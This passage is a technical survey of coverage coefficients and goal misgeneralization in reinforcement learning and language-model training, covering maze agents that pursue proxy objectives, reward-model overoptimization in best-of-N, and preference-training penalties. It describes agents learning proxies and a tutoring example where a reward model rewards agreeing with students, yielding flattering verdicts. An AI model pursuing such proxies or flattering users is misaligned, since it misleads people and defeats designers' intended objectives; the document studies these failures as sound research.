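Some differences between reward functions can't be detected from behaviour, even with every possible task available. Amin and colleagues prove that two reward functions lead to the same optimal policies on all their tasks if and only if they differ by a constant. Differences in scale can be detected in their setting because the known task rewards provide a unit of measurement. For example, a task that gives a reward of 0.75 for going the other way distinguishes an agent that values reaching the cheese at 0.5 from one that values it at 1. Without such task rewards, doubling every reward changes no choice.

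Other kinds of data rule out fewer wrong objectives. Comparisons between actions in the same situation don't reveal a bonus that applies to all of them. Such a bonus is harmless if the agent makes a single choice in each situation it is given, but not if its actions help determine which situation comes next. For example, a mouse with a learned bonus for well-lit mazes might go looking for light. Totals for whole runs don't reveal how the reward is divided between steps. The reward that was 0.5 too high at step 1 and 0.5 too low at step 2 ranked every two-step policy correctly, but it would favour stopping after one step if a new environment allowed it.

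Coverage can't correct wrong labels either. If a sensor reports cheese whenever the mouse stands on a yellow tile, a learner with records of every tile in every maze will identify the sensor's reward exactly and rule out the intended objective.

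## Do the ratios predict what trained agents do?

Theorems about α and κ bound how badly a trained policy can do, but many different policies satisfy those bounds, and only experiments can show which ones training produces. The most direct evidence comes from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who varied α in three small grid worlds and checked which objective the agents pursued.

### Three grid worlds

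In each world a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 maze with randomly placed walls, and it can see the whole maze.

| World | Proxy objective | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Smallest α at which random sampling worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
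| Keys and chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

The intended objective is to reach the cheese in the first two worlds and to open chests in the third. Opening a chest uses up a key, so collecting keys helps when they are scarce but wastes time when they are plentiful.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried values of α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as baselines. They tested every agent on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator, so β was close to 1. The last column of the table gives the results for random sampling, the standard method, which draws fresh levels from a fixed distribution throughout training. Below those values of α, the mouse still earned a high return on ordinary levels, and on distinguishing levels it capably pursued the proxy. (For keys and chests, where the proxy is hard to define exactly, the evidence is the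 number of keys the mouse carried.)

These tests include the running example, with α = 0.01 and β close to 1. The trained mouse went to the corner, even though its training data was more than enough to rule out that policy. Training ran for 200 million steps in 256 parallel mazes, with new mazes every 128 steps, or about 1.6 million levels. Around 16,000 of them were distinguishing. The learner described earlier, which rejects any policy that fails even once, needed only about 100 distinguishing levels to eliminate the corner policy and others like it.

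### The same ratio, different outcomes

Deployment levels in these experiments come from the distinguishing generator, which also supplies a share α of the training levels. The ordinary generator never produces a maze with the cheese away from the corner, so such mazes are 1/α times as common in deployment as in training. The same is true in the other two worlds, so κ is 1/α in all three. At α = 0.01, κ is 100 in every world, yet random sampling failed in two worlds and succeeded in the third.

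This doesn't contradict the transfer bound, which permits both success and complete failure when κ is 100 and the training regret is 0.01. Agents generally did better as α rose, as κ predicts. But κ could not have predicted the thresholds, because random sampling needed a κ of about 10 in two worlds and worked with a κ of 100 in the other.

Part of the difference may come from how much reward an agent loses by pursuing the proxy on each level, which κ ignores. Reaching the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes there first gets no reward. A mouse that visits the corner first can still go on to the cheese, and with the discount factor of 0.999 used in training, a 40-step detour reduces its reward by only about 4 per cent. Similarly, an agent that collects spare keys reaches the chests later but can still open them. The two worlds with the higher threshold are the ones where an agent can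 pursue the proxy first and lose little reward. This explanation fits the pattern, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test it, and the worlds differ in other ways.

An infinite κ does not reliably predict failure either. Langosco and colleagues trained mouse agents in mazes with the cheese placed at random within a region around one corner, then tested them with the cheese anywhere in the maze. κ is infinite whenever the region leaves out part of the maze, but performance still improved steadily as the region grew. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a variant in which only the distinguishing levels had the cheese at random within such a region. Random sampling gave low returns for every region size, while methods that select levels by regret sometimes produced agents that found the cheese outside the region.

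The first experiment to vary α was more encouraging. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which it runs through a level to collect a coin. When the coin was always at the far end in training, the agent learned to run to the end and often skipped the coin when the researchers moved it. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels largely prevented this. That share gives a κ of about 50, well above the largest κ the mouse in the corner world could handle. The researchers tried no smaller positive share, so even less might be enough in CoinRun.

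In CoinRun, one training run also produced two different proxies. The agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The actor and the critic had learned from the same experience, so no ratio calculated from the data could have predicted that they would differ.

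### Selecting levels by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested two methods that train the mouse against a regret-maximising adversary. Prioritized level replay stores the highest-regret levels it has sampled and trains on them. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to stored levels. In the main experiments, these edits could change walls or the mouse's starting square but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

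In the corner world, every version of both methods worked at α = 0.01, where random sampling had failed, and some worked at lower values. ACCEL did best when it was given the exact highest possible return on each level, which the researchers computed by solving the maze. It was then robust in all three worlds at every positive α they tried. At α = 0.00001, a sample of 1.6 million levels contains about 16 distinguishing ones, which ACCEL could multiply by editing them. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese or changed the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL succeeded even at α = 0.

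The ratio roughly predicts this, provided κ is calculated from the levels the agent trains on and not from the original generator. An adversary that raises the share of distinguishing levels from 1 per cent to 50 per cent cuts κ from 100 to about 2, if it keeps the mix within each group the same. In nearly every setting, the adversary selected distinguishing levels more often than they occurred in the generator.

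The exception was keys and chests with the practical estimate of regret described earlier, which is too low on levels where the mouse has never done well. The mouse is unlikely to get a high return by chance on levels with ten keys and only three chests, so the adversary passes over these levels, which are the ones that matter. ACCEL did worse than random sampling with this estimate. Its extra flexibility seems to have hurt, because it gave ACCEL more ways to follow the misleading estimate.

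*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* likewise finds that existing regret estimates miss challenging levels, and proposes a new one that outperformed them, especially in larger environments. The paper focuses on general performance on new levels, so whether the new estimate would help the mouse with the keys is still unknown.

### Unfinished training or a bias towards the proxy?

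There are two obvious explanations for a mouse that still goes to the corner after seeing thousands of levels where this fails. Training may have stopped too early, leaving a small error that falls on the rare levels. Or the algorithm may have an inductive bias, a tendency to find some policies more readily than others that fit the data equally well or better.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the first explanation in the dish world by extending random sampling from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. At α = 0.001 the mouse gradually stopped going to the dish, so unfinished training explains that failure. At lower values of α the extra steps helped less and less, and after 1.5 billion steps the mouse still did worse than it did after 200 million with most of the regret-based methods. They used three random seeds and the world where random sampling had done best, so it isn't clear that longer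 training would fix the corner world at α = 0.01.

They tested inductive bias by changing what the mouse sees. Its input is a stack of grids called channels, each marking the position of one kind of object. In the main experiments, six identical channels marked the dish and one marked the cheese. With a single dish channel, every training method was fairly robust even at small α. Extra dish channels made random sampling much more likely to fail but made little difference to the regret-based methods.

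This is the clearest evidence that coverage doesn't determine the outcome. Changing the number of channels didn't change the levels, actions or rewards, so α and κ stayed the same. Feature coverage doesn't change either, at least for linear functions, because a copy of an existing feature adds no new function to the set.

A small linear model shows how copies can matter anyway. Suppose the mouse predicts reward by adding up weights on the seven channels, one for the cheese and six for the dish, all starting at zero. On ordinary levels the cheese and dish are together, so every channel gets the same correction each time and every weight ends up at 1/7. The prediction is then perfect on these levels, but 6/7 of it comes from the dish and 1/7 from the cheese. With only one dish channel, the two would contribute equally, and a little training on distinguishing levels would give the cheese the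 larger weight. With six, that training has to correct a large error, and since distinguishing levels make up only a share α of training, the correction takes time proportional to 1/α.

In this model, the bias sets the size of the initial error and the length of training determines whether it is corrected, so the two explanations are complementary. The model also fits the long runs reasonably well. If α = 0.001 takes more than 200 million steps, α = 0.0001 should take more than 2 billion, which is longer than anyone trained at that value. A real network may not behave this way.

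Brown and Young fitted a more complex model of the same type to 298 agents. They trained each agent to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, in one or two stages, then put it in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it went to. For agents trained without distracting objects, a single score per object predicted the more popular choice in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs.

Brown and Young's model gives each feature a salience, which controls how fast training raises its value. In the simplest version, all values start at zero and features don't interact, so each feature of the goal gets credit in proportion to the square of its salience. If a cross shape has a salience of 2 and the colour red has 1, training on red crosses gives four fifths of the credit to the shape. Six copies of a channel have the same effect as a salience of √6. After Brown and Young fitted the saliences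 to agents trained in one stage, the model successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained in two.

The saliences have to come from experiments, though, and may not carry over to a new setting. Brown and Young found that shape usually counted for more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. Training never separated colour from shape in either case, so coverage was equally bad, yet the agents favoured opposite features. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed and did not vary α, so their results don't show how much contrary evidence would overcome a given salience.

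### More levels or more data?

Offline experiments are closer to the setting of the coverage theorems, but they have mostly measured return, not which objective the agent pursues. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of improving a dataset for the 16 Procgen games. When they spread one million transitions over more levels, from 200 up to 100,000, returns on new levels rose substantially for every algorithm they tested this way. When they kept the 200 levels and collected up to ten times as much data, returns rose only slightly and the gap between training levels and new ones hardly changed.

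This matches the earlier bound for a finite sample of levels, in which more runs through the same levels reduce only one of two error terms. Another of their results fits the theory less well. Across many levels, imitation beat every offline reinforcement learning method tested, even when half the data came from a policy that scored half as much as the expert. In theory, pessimistic methods should beat imitation when the log contains a lot of poor behaviour, and on single levels they did at least as well as imitation with such data.

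In a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, *Multi-task Offline Reinforcement Learning with CQL*, Lipinskas (2024) repeated part of this work in a small grid of four rooms and got different results. Imitation and CQL, a pessimistic method, performed about equally well in most tests, though CQL did better on the largest dataset of runs that began with random wandering. More varied behaviour helped, as in the earlier work, but so did more data from the same 40 layouts.

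The studies may disagree less about dataset size than they appear to. Mediratta and colleagues started with 5,000 transitions per level, while Lipinskas started with 25 per layout, which is barely one run, and stopped at 2,500. In the thesis, more data may have filled gaps within each layout that the larger study's starting data already covered, although Procgen levels are also bigger. Lipinskas acknowledges that the thesis had no validation set for choosing the settings and that its results depended heavily on the random seed.

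Mediratta and colleagues drew their test levels from the same generators as their training levels, as Cobbe and colleagues had done. Their result is therefore good evidence that an agent learns to play by training on varied levels, but it is not good evidence about which objective the agent learns.

Newer work on language-model agents has a similar gap. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) varies the breadth of the training tasks but scores success and exploration. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) argues that existing methods mostly measure surface diversity, such as differences between task descriptions, which may not reflect what a model learns.

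### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments can separate the effect of κ from that of α, because κ was either 1/α or infinite. A better design would hold α at 0.01 and always put the cheese by the far wall in deployment. One training set would put the cheese there in every distinguishing level, and another would put it there in only a tenth of them and in various other places in the rest. If the mazes were otherwise alike, κ would be 100 for the first set and 1,000 for the second. If agents trained on the second set failed no more often than those trained on the first, κ would add nothing to α as a predictor.

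The comparison should be between agents with the same training regret rather than the same number of training steps, since the transfer bound multiplies κ by that regret. Training regret is small and hard to measure directly. At α = 0.001, a mouse that always goes to the corner fails on one training level in a thousand, and estimating that rate to within about 10 per cent takes around 100,000 randomly drawn levels. Measuring regret separately on ordinary and distinguishing levels, then weighting the two results by each type's share of the training levels, would take far fewer.

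Testing the concentrability coefficient C_π would require a fixed log, because an online agent's data distribution changes as its policy improves. Researchers could build several logs from the same mazes, varying only how often the mouse takes each route, as in logs A and B, and calculate the coefficient exactly for each log. They would also need a control group trained on wrong rewards, since an agent can behave well offline just by staying close to its data.

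The test levels should separate several candidate objectives at once, so that a mouse that heads for anything yellow isn't mistaken for one that pursues cheese. The experiment would also have to be repeated on identical data with different networks, input encodings and seeds. In the dish world, changing the number of channels at a fixed α turned success into failure. If that kind of change generally matters more than a tenfold change in κ, the coefficient will be a poor predictor of what agents learn, even if the theorems are sound.

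## What does coverage show about language models?

A language model is a policy whose states are prompts and whose actions are responses. Later stages of training usually start from an existing model, called the reference model. It generates the responses that people or programs then score, so its distribution takes the place of μ. If we treat a whole response as one action, the model makes a single decision per prompt, like the mouse at the fork.

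Language models remove one obstacle to measuring coverage. A mouse's occupancy depends on transitions that may be unknown, but a language model assigns an explicit probability to every response. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A designer can therefore calculate how much more likely one model is than another to write a given response.

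Multiplying the per-token ratios also makes the ratio for a whole response large. Every unfinished response is a separate state, as in the maze whose branches never rejoin, so a ratio of only 1.05 per token grows to about 17,000 over 200 tokens.

### The coverage profile

With so many possible responses, the largest ratio may belong to one that hardly ever matters. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure how often the ratio is large instead. Their coverage profile is

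Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = Pr( π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N )

where π is the target policy, π̂ is the model, x is a random prompt and y is the target's response to it. If the concentrability coefficient is below N, the profile at N is zero.

Suppose each question has one correct response, which the target always gives. The model gives it with probability 0.2 on 90% of the questions and 0.001 on the other 10%. The ratios are 5 and 1,000, so the coefficient is 1,000, but the profile is only 0.1 for any N greater than 5 and at most 1,000.

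N is also the number of attempts in best-of-N sampling, where the model writes N responses and a grader picks the one with the highest score. With a reliable grader and 20 attempts, the model in the example fails on about 11 per cent of questions, nearly all of them hard ones. With 5,000 attempts, it fails on fewer than one in a thousand.

Chen and colleagues prove that the profile bounds how far best-of-N falls short of the target's success rate, both from above and from below. If the profile at M is at most a half, 2M log(1/ε) attempts are enough to reduce the shortfall to at most Cov_M + ε. For any model and target, there is also a task on which N attempts fall short by at least half of Cov_2N. One such task rewards only responses whose ratio is 2N or more. On any prompt, a single attempt then succeeds at most 1/(2N) times as often as the target, so N attempts succeed at most half as often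 as the target.

The ideal policy for a task is usually unknown, so Chen and colleagues study how well a model covers its training data, and assume that the data contain good responses reasonably often. Response probabilities under the data distribution are also generally unknown, except in distillation, where a model learns from a teacher model whose probabilities are available.

### Why coverage can improve faster than cross-entropy

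Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to recorded text. Apart from a constant that the model can't affect, this equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the data's probability and the model's. The coverage profile is the share of responses for which that logarithm is at least log N. A small average therefore limits the profile:

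Cov_N ≤ KL / (log N − 1 + 1/N)

The KL divergence is an average, so a few responses can make it large. Suppose one response in a thousand belongs to a rare kind, and a sample of 500 contains none of that kind, which happens 61 per cent of the time. A model that fits the sample exactly gives the rare kind zero probability. The KL divergence is then infinite, but the coverage profile is 0.001 for every N of 2 or more.

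Length has a similar effect, because the KL divergence of a response adds up over its tokens. Chen and colleagues give a simple class of models in which this divergence can be as large as H/(4n) for responses of H tokens and n training records. Their bound on the coverage profile for models of this type depends only logarithmically on H.

1. If a model has poor coverage at N, it gives some share of the data's responses at most 1/N of their true probability. A large enough sample contains a similar share of them.
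2. Each of these responses lowers the model's log-likelihood by at least log N compared with the true distribution.
3. The model can make up some of this loss by giving other recorded responses more than their true probability. Its probabilities must add up to 1, which limits the gain.
4. The best-fitting model scores at least as well as the true distribution, so it can't have many responses of the first kind. The larger N is, the fewer it can have.

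How far the probabilities fall below 1/N makes no difference, so the huge ratios that long responses can produce do no extra harm. The argument assumes that the true distribution is among the candidates and that training finds the best fit. Chen and colleagues prove that a model trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model after each training example, can have poor coverage on long responses if training passes through the data only once.

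### Finding paths through graphs

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas on small transformers that learned to find paths through graphs. Each graph had eight layers of four nodes between the start and the finish, and two layers offered a choice of two usable nodes. At these choices, the training paths followed a rule about odd and even numbers in 90 per cent of graphs and the opposite rule in the rest. A clue in each graph showed which rule applied, but it was too hard for the models to learn.

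Over 50,000 steps of fine-tuning, the KL divergence fell steadily, while coverage improved at first and then got worse. For large N, the coverage profile predicted best-of-N success better than the KL divergence.

A simplified calculation shows how KL divergence can improve while coverage gets worse. Suppose the model can't distinguish the two kinds of graph and assigns probability only to the two paths that the rules select. If it gives each path probability 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.69 and the profile at N = 4 is zero. If it gives the common rule's path 0.9 and the other 0.1, the KL divergence falls to 0.33, but the profile rises to 0.1 and the success rate with eight attempts drops from 99.6 to 95.7 per cent.

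A second experiment varied the number of intermediate layers from 8 to 16 to 24. In 5 per cent of the graphs, half of the layers offered a choice that followed a rule too hard to learn. At the end of training, the KL divergence was proportional to path length, while the profile didn't depend on it. If the model guesses at every such choice, these graphs contribute about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42 to the KL divergence at the three lengths, but 0.05 to the profile at N = 10 at every length. Chen and colleagues designed both tasks to make the two measures differ, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary pretraining.

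They also propose four ways to improve coverage:

- *Normalise the gradients*, so that long responses don't cause oversized updates.
- *Keep training during use*, by updating the model after each token it writes and resetting it after the response.
- *Cut off updates in distillation* once the accumulated disagreement between teacher and student on a response reaches log N.
- *Hold a tournament between checkpoints*, which are saved versions of the model. For each pair, count how often one gives a held-out response at least N times the probability that the other does, and choose the checkpoint with the smallest worst-case count.

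In the simplified example with N = 4, the tournament would choose the even-handed model and cross-entropy would choose the other. In the graph experiment, the tournament also picked checkpoints that did better at best-of-N than the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence. The guarantees for the other three methods apply to models that are linear in fixed features.

### When the grader is wrong

In practice the grader is often a reward model, a network that learned to predict people's judgements. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse best-of-N with an imperfect one. Let C be the average ratio between the comparison policy's probabilities and the reference model's, taken over the comparison policy's responses. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's responses. With rewards between 0 and 1 and N somewhat larger than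 C, the regret is at most about

C log(1/ε) / N + √(N ε²)

More attempts shrink the first term, because they are more likely to include a good response, but they increase the second, because they are also more likely to include one that the reward model overrates.

Suppose a fifth of the reference model's responses are correct and have a true reward of 0.9, while one in a thousand is an incorrect response that has a true reward of 0 but gets a score of 1 from the reward model. With 20 attempts, the chance of finding a correct response is 98.8 per cent and the chance of choosing an incorrect response of this kind is 2 per cent. With 5,000 attempts, the chance of choosing one rises to 99.3 per cent, even though the coverage coefficient for correct responses is only 5.

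Huang, Block and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a regret below about √(Cε²), and give a pessimistic method that achieves this. The method limits how much more likely a response can become than it was under the reference model. In the example, with a moderate penalty (β = 0.1 in their notation), its target probability of choosing the fake is only 0.6 per cent, however many attempts it has. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the score from the reward model kept rising. The pessimistic method avoided this decline in accuracy.

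### Coverage in preference training

Preference training uses pairs of responses in which a judge has marked the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the designer fits a reward model to the pairs, then trains the language model on fresh responses that the reward model scores. A KL divergence penalty keeps the new model close to the reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses a fixed set of pairs to raise the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one, without a reward model or fresh responses.

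*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO needs the reference model to cover every possible policy, while RLHF with a bounded reward model needs it to cover only policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

The proof uses three responses, one of which the reference model never generates. Suppose the other two are equally good and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, so it is the same for a model that gives them 0.5 each and for one that gives them 0.01 each and the unseen response 0.98. In RLHF, the penalty would reflect the change because it is calculated on samples from the new model.

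Song and colleagues added a penalty to DPO for KL divergence from the reference model, using fresh responses that need no labels. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49.

As in offline reinforcement learning, though, a logarithmic penalty grows slowly with the ratio. If the new model writes a response once in a hundred times and the reference model writes it once in ten million, the ratio is 100,000, but the response adds only about 0.1 to the KL divergence. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that this makes the usual penalty too weak to give a single-policy guarantee. They replace it with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the average ratio under the new model, about 1,000 in this example.

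This takes a one-line change to DPO, replacing log z with z + log z, where z is the ratio of the new model's probability to the reference model's. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty can make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as it is under the reference model. The new penalty lowers that limit to about 11 times. The lower limit gives the single-policy guarantee, although the best penalty weight depends on a coefficient the designer doesn't know.

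These results treat coverage as fixed, but coverage changes if the model writes new responses for the judge during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of DPO that works in rounds. Each batch of labels brings the model closer to the target policy, so its next batch of responses covers the target better and is more informative.

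Suppose C is the worst feature coverage of the target by any model within a distance R of it, and ε is the acceptable error in the model's parameters. Up to constants and some other factors, a learner with a fixed dataset from the reference model may need C/ε² labels, while the version with rounds needs the larger of C log(R/ε) and R²/ε². For C = 10,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, the learner with a fixed dataset may need a million labels, and the version with rounds needs about 46,000. The first batch must still contain about C labels, because until then the model hardly ever writes an informative response.

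Kim and colleagues also show how to avoid the dependence on C. Half of each batch comes from the current model and half from a fixed set of prompts and responses, chosen in advance to vary in every feature direction. With this mix, two rounds are enough. They assume that the features are known and that the judge's choices follow the intended reward, apart from random noise. They note that if the judge has other preferences, the model will learn those instead.

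### Prompts on which two objectives agree

All of these guarantees take the distribution of prompts as given. Chen and colleagues assume that this distribution is the same in pretraining and later training, and point out that if it changed, another coefficient would be needed. For language models, that coefficient corresponds to the level ratio κ.

Suppose a tutoring model must judge whether a student's answer is right. The intended objective rewards a correct verdict, and a proxy objective rewards agreeing with the student. The students always believe their answers. On every prompt, the reference model outputs "right" half the time and "wrong" half the time. In deployment, all the students' answers are wrong.

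| Share of training prompts with a wrong answer | Coefficient of the truthful policy on each prompt | Training regret of always agreeing | Prompt ratio in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | infinite |

The truthful response is equally easy to reach in every row, and best-of-8 with a reliable grader would find it 99.6 per cent of the time, even in deployment. But in the last row, a reward model that scores agreement fits the training data perfectly. If that reward model grades the eight attempts in deployment, best-of-8 will return the flattering response 99.6 per cent of the time, and more attempts will raise that figure. The reference model covers both responses equally well, so the outcome depends on which objective the grader has learned.

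Training in rounds doesn't help, because it produces new responses to the same prompts, and the student is right on every prompt. To separate the two objectives, the designer has to add prompts with wrong answers and make sure the judge marks the responses correctly.

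## Can the coefficients be computed for a real training distribution?

A designer can calculate how likely a language model is to write a given response, but not how often each kind of prompt will appear in deployment. For other agents, the designer usually knows even less. The formulas require five inputs, and a simulator provides only some of them.

| Ingredient | Where a designer could get it |
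|---|---|
| Transition rules | The simulator, which can run any policy on any level |
| Training distribution of levels | The generator's settings, or a count over sampled levels |
| Occupancy of the optimal policy | The simulator, if a solver can find an optimal policy, as in a small maze |
| Deployment distribution of levels | Records from deployment, or a guess |
| Candidate proxy objectives | The designer's own ideas about what could go wrong |

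Steier notes that nobody can calculate the exact coefficient of an unknown optimal policy, and suggests estimating coverage for a candidate policy instead. This estimate helps check the policy's estimated return, but it doesn't show whether the objective is wrong. A mouse's policy of always going to the corner has a coefficient of 1.11 with log A and 1 with log B, so its coverage looks excellent.

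The level ratio κ is easier to check because it depends only on the two distributions of levels, but it is hard to estimate from samples.

### Why the maximum is fragile

Suppose a designer samples 20,000 training levels and finds none with the cheese by the far wall. With 95 per cent confidence, such levels make up at most 0.00015 of the training distribution, and possibly none of it. If such levels make up a tenth of deployment, κ is at least about 670 and may be infinite. Sampling more levels and still finding none of this kind would raise the lower limit but could not show that κ is finite.

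Small differences between training and deployment also multiply across features. Suppose a level has 50 independent features, such as tile colours, each with two values that are equally common in training. In deployment, one value of each feature occurs 55 per cent of the time. The ratio of deployment to training probability is only 1.1 for each of these values, but it is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, for a level with the more common value of all 50 features. Such a level occurs about once in 10¹⁵ training levels, so a training sample would almost certainly not include one.

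The average squared ratio, also called the second moment, is less sensitive to levels like this:

M₂ = Σ P_deploy(θ)² / P_train(θ)

M₂ can never exceed κ. Their logarithms are both Rényi divergences, a family of measures that never decrease from averages towards the maximum, as *Relative Entropy via Distribution of Observables* (2022) recalls. For the 50 features, M₂ is 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64. This is far below κ because, as *Contraction of Rényi Divergences for Discrete Channels* (2026) explains, if deployment changes probabilities by a small proportion t, the logarithm of the maximum ratio grows in proportion to t, but the logarithm of M₂ grows in proportion to t².

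M₂ also gives a bound on regret. If regret on each level lies between 0 and 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

deployment regret ≤ √(M₂ × training regret)

The square root makes this bound weaker when the training regret is very small. The table compares the two bounds for a training regret of 0.0005.

| | κ | M₂ | Bound from κ | Bound from M₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 slightly shifted features | 117 | 1.64 | 0.059 | 0.029 |
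| Running example | 100 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

In the running example every deployment level has the same ratio, so averaging doesn't help. M₂ is also infinite if any deployment level is missing from training. A designer can avoid this by setting a limit N and treating every level with a larger ratio as a total loss:

deployment regret ≤ N × training regret + share of deployment levels with a ratio above N

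If one deployment level in a thousand never occurs in training and the others have ratios of at most 2, a training regret of 0.01 guarantees a deployment regret of at most 0.021, even though κ is infinite. (The coverage profile for language models similarly measures how often a ratio is large.)

A third option is to group levels into coarse events, such as "the cheese is away from the corner", and compare the probabilities of the events. This needs far fewer samples. *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010) gives the maximum ratio as the largest ratio over all possible events, and notes that grouping outcomes cannot raise it. Each event's ratio is therefore a lower bound on κ, which can be high even when the ratios for all the coarse events are low. The event ratios give a valid bound on regret only if the policy does equally well on all levels within an event, or if those levels occur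 in the same proportions in training and deployment.

### Estimating ratios with a classifier

If the designer has examples from both distributions, a classifier can estimate the ratio for each level. The method has three steps:

1. Collect equal numbers of training and deployment levels.
2. Train a classifier to predict which set a level came from.
3. If the classifier gives a level probability p of coming from deployment, estimate its ratio as p/(1 − p).

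The result is least reliable for the largest ratios. A probability of 0.99 corresponds to a ratio of 99, and 0.995 to a ratio of 199, so an error of 0.005 in the classifier's probability roughly doubles the estimate. The classifier may also fail to use the feature that matters. If it doesn't use the position of the cheese, it will give every level a probability near one half, and the estimated ratios will all be near 1.

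Steier applies this method to state-action pairs, comparing the log with simulated runs of a candidate policy in a learned model. If those runs start on training levels, the comparison can't detect a change in the mix of levels.

A designer can summarise the estimated ratios w as an effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size (ESS) is roughly the number of deployment levels that would be as informative as the weighted training sample. If one of 1,000 training levels has a ratio of 100 and the other 999 each have a ratio of about 0.9, the ESS is about 92. Dividing 1,000 by 92 gives 10.8, an estimate of M₂. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) describes a more conservative version that divides the sum of the ratios by the largest one. In this example it gives 10, and dividing 1,000 by 10 recovers the maximum ratio of 100.

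A low ESS is a warning, but *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) points out that a high one doesn't show that there is no problem. *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) notes that the weights can all be equal even when the two distributions differ. For example, suppose the cheese is always in the corner in training but only half the time in deployment. Every training level then has a ratio of 0.5. With 1,000 levels the ESS is 1,000, the maximum, even though half of deployment is missing from training. The average ratio would reveal the problem, because it should be 1 but is 0.5, the share of deployment that the training levels cover.

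### Leverage scores and a deployment gate

Leverage scores measure coverage through features instead of probabilities. The designer lists the features x of every record, stacks them as the rows of a matrix X and computes

τ = xᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x

for each record, where λ is a small positive number that keeps the inverse finite. A score near 1 means that hardly any other record has similar features, and a score near 0 means that many do.

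The scores are misleading if the designer computes them only for records in the log. Suppose all 10,000 recorded walks reach both the cheese and the corner, so their features are all (1, 1). With λ = 1, each has a score of about 0.0001, which suggests excellent coverage. But a walk in deployment that reaches only the cheese has features (1, 0) and a score of about 0.5. Recording more walks that reach both would lower the scores in the log but barely change the deployment score. The designer should therefore compute scores for the walks expected in deployment and include the feature that distinguishes the two objectives.

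Steier combines these measures into a test that a dataset must pass before anyone uses it to improve a policy. At every step, the ESS must be at least 200, the 99th percentile of the estimated ratios at most 30, and the 95th percentile of the leverage scores at most 0.5. Steier presents these thresholds as practical defaults and lists reliable confidence intervals for coverage estimates as an open problem.

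A dataset can pass all three tests and still have a large κ. Suppose 500 of 100,000 training levels are distinguishing, with walks divided evenly between the cheese and the corner, and every deployment level is distinguishing. If we apply the gate to levels, the ratio is 200 on those 500 and zero on the rest. The ratio's 99th percentile is therefore zero, the ESS is 500 and the highest leverage score is about 0.002.

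Passing is partly justified here, since 500 distinguishing levels are enough to estimate how well a given policy will do in deployment. But the corner policy's training regret is only 0.005, so ordinary training may still produce it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the corner world at α = 0.01, where the same calculation gives an effective sample size (ESS) of about 16,000, and the mouse still went to the corner. A high ESS shows that the data contain a lot of evidence, but that evidence can still have little weight in the training average, which a high κ would show.

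### Counting distinct situations

A simpler measure is the number of different state-action pairs in a dataset. In *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Schweighofer and colleagues divide this number by the same count for a reference dataset of equal size, which contains everything an online agent recorded while learning in the same environment. For large datasets, they estimate the counts with HyperLogLog, which needs little memory.

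They built 150 datasets from six deterministic environments, using random, expert, mixed and noisy policies and the online agent's own records. They then trained nine algorithms on every dataset with five random seeds, a total of 6,750 runs. Deep Q-networks and their variants, which estimate values without staying close to the logged behaviour, needed datasets with high counts. Imitation needed data with high returns. Algorithms that kept the policy close to the logged behaviour did well if the dataset had either high counts or high returns.

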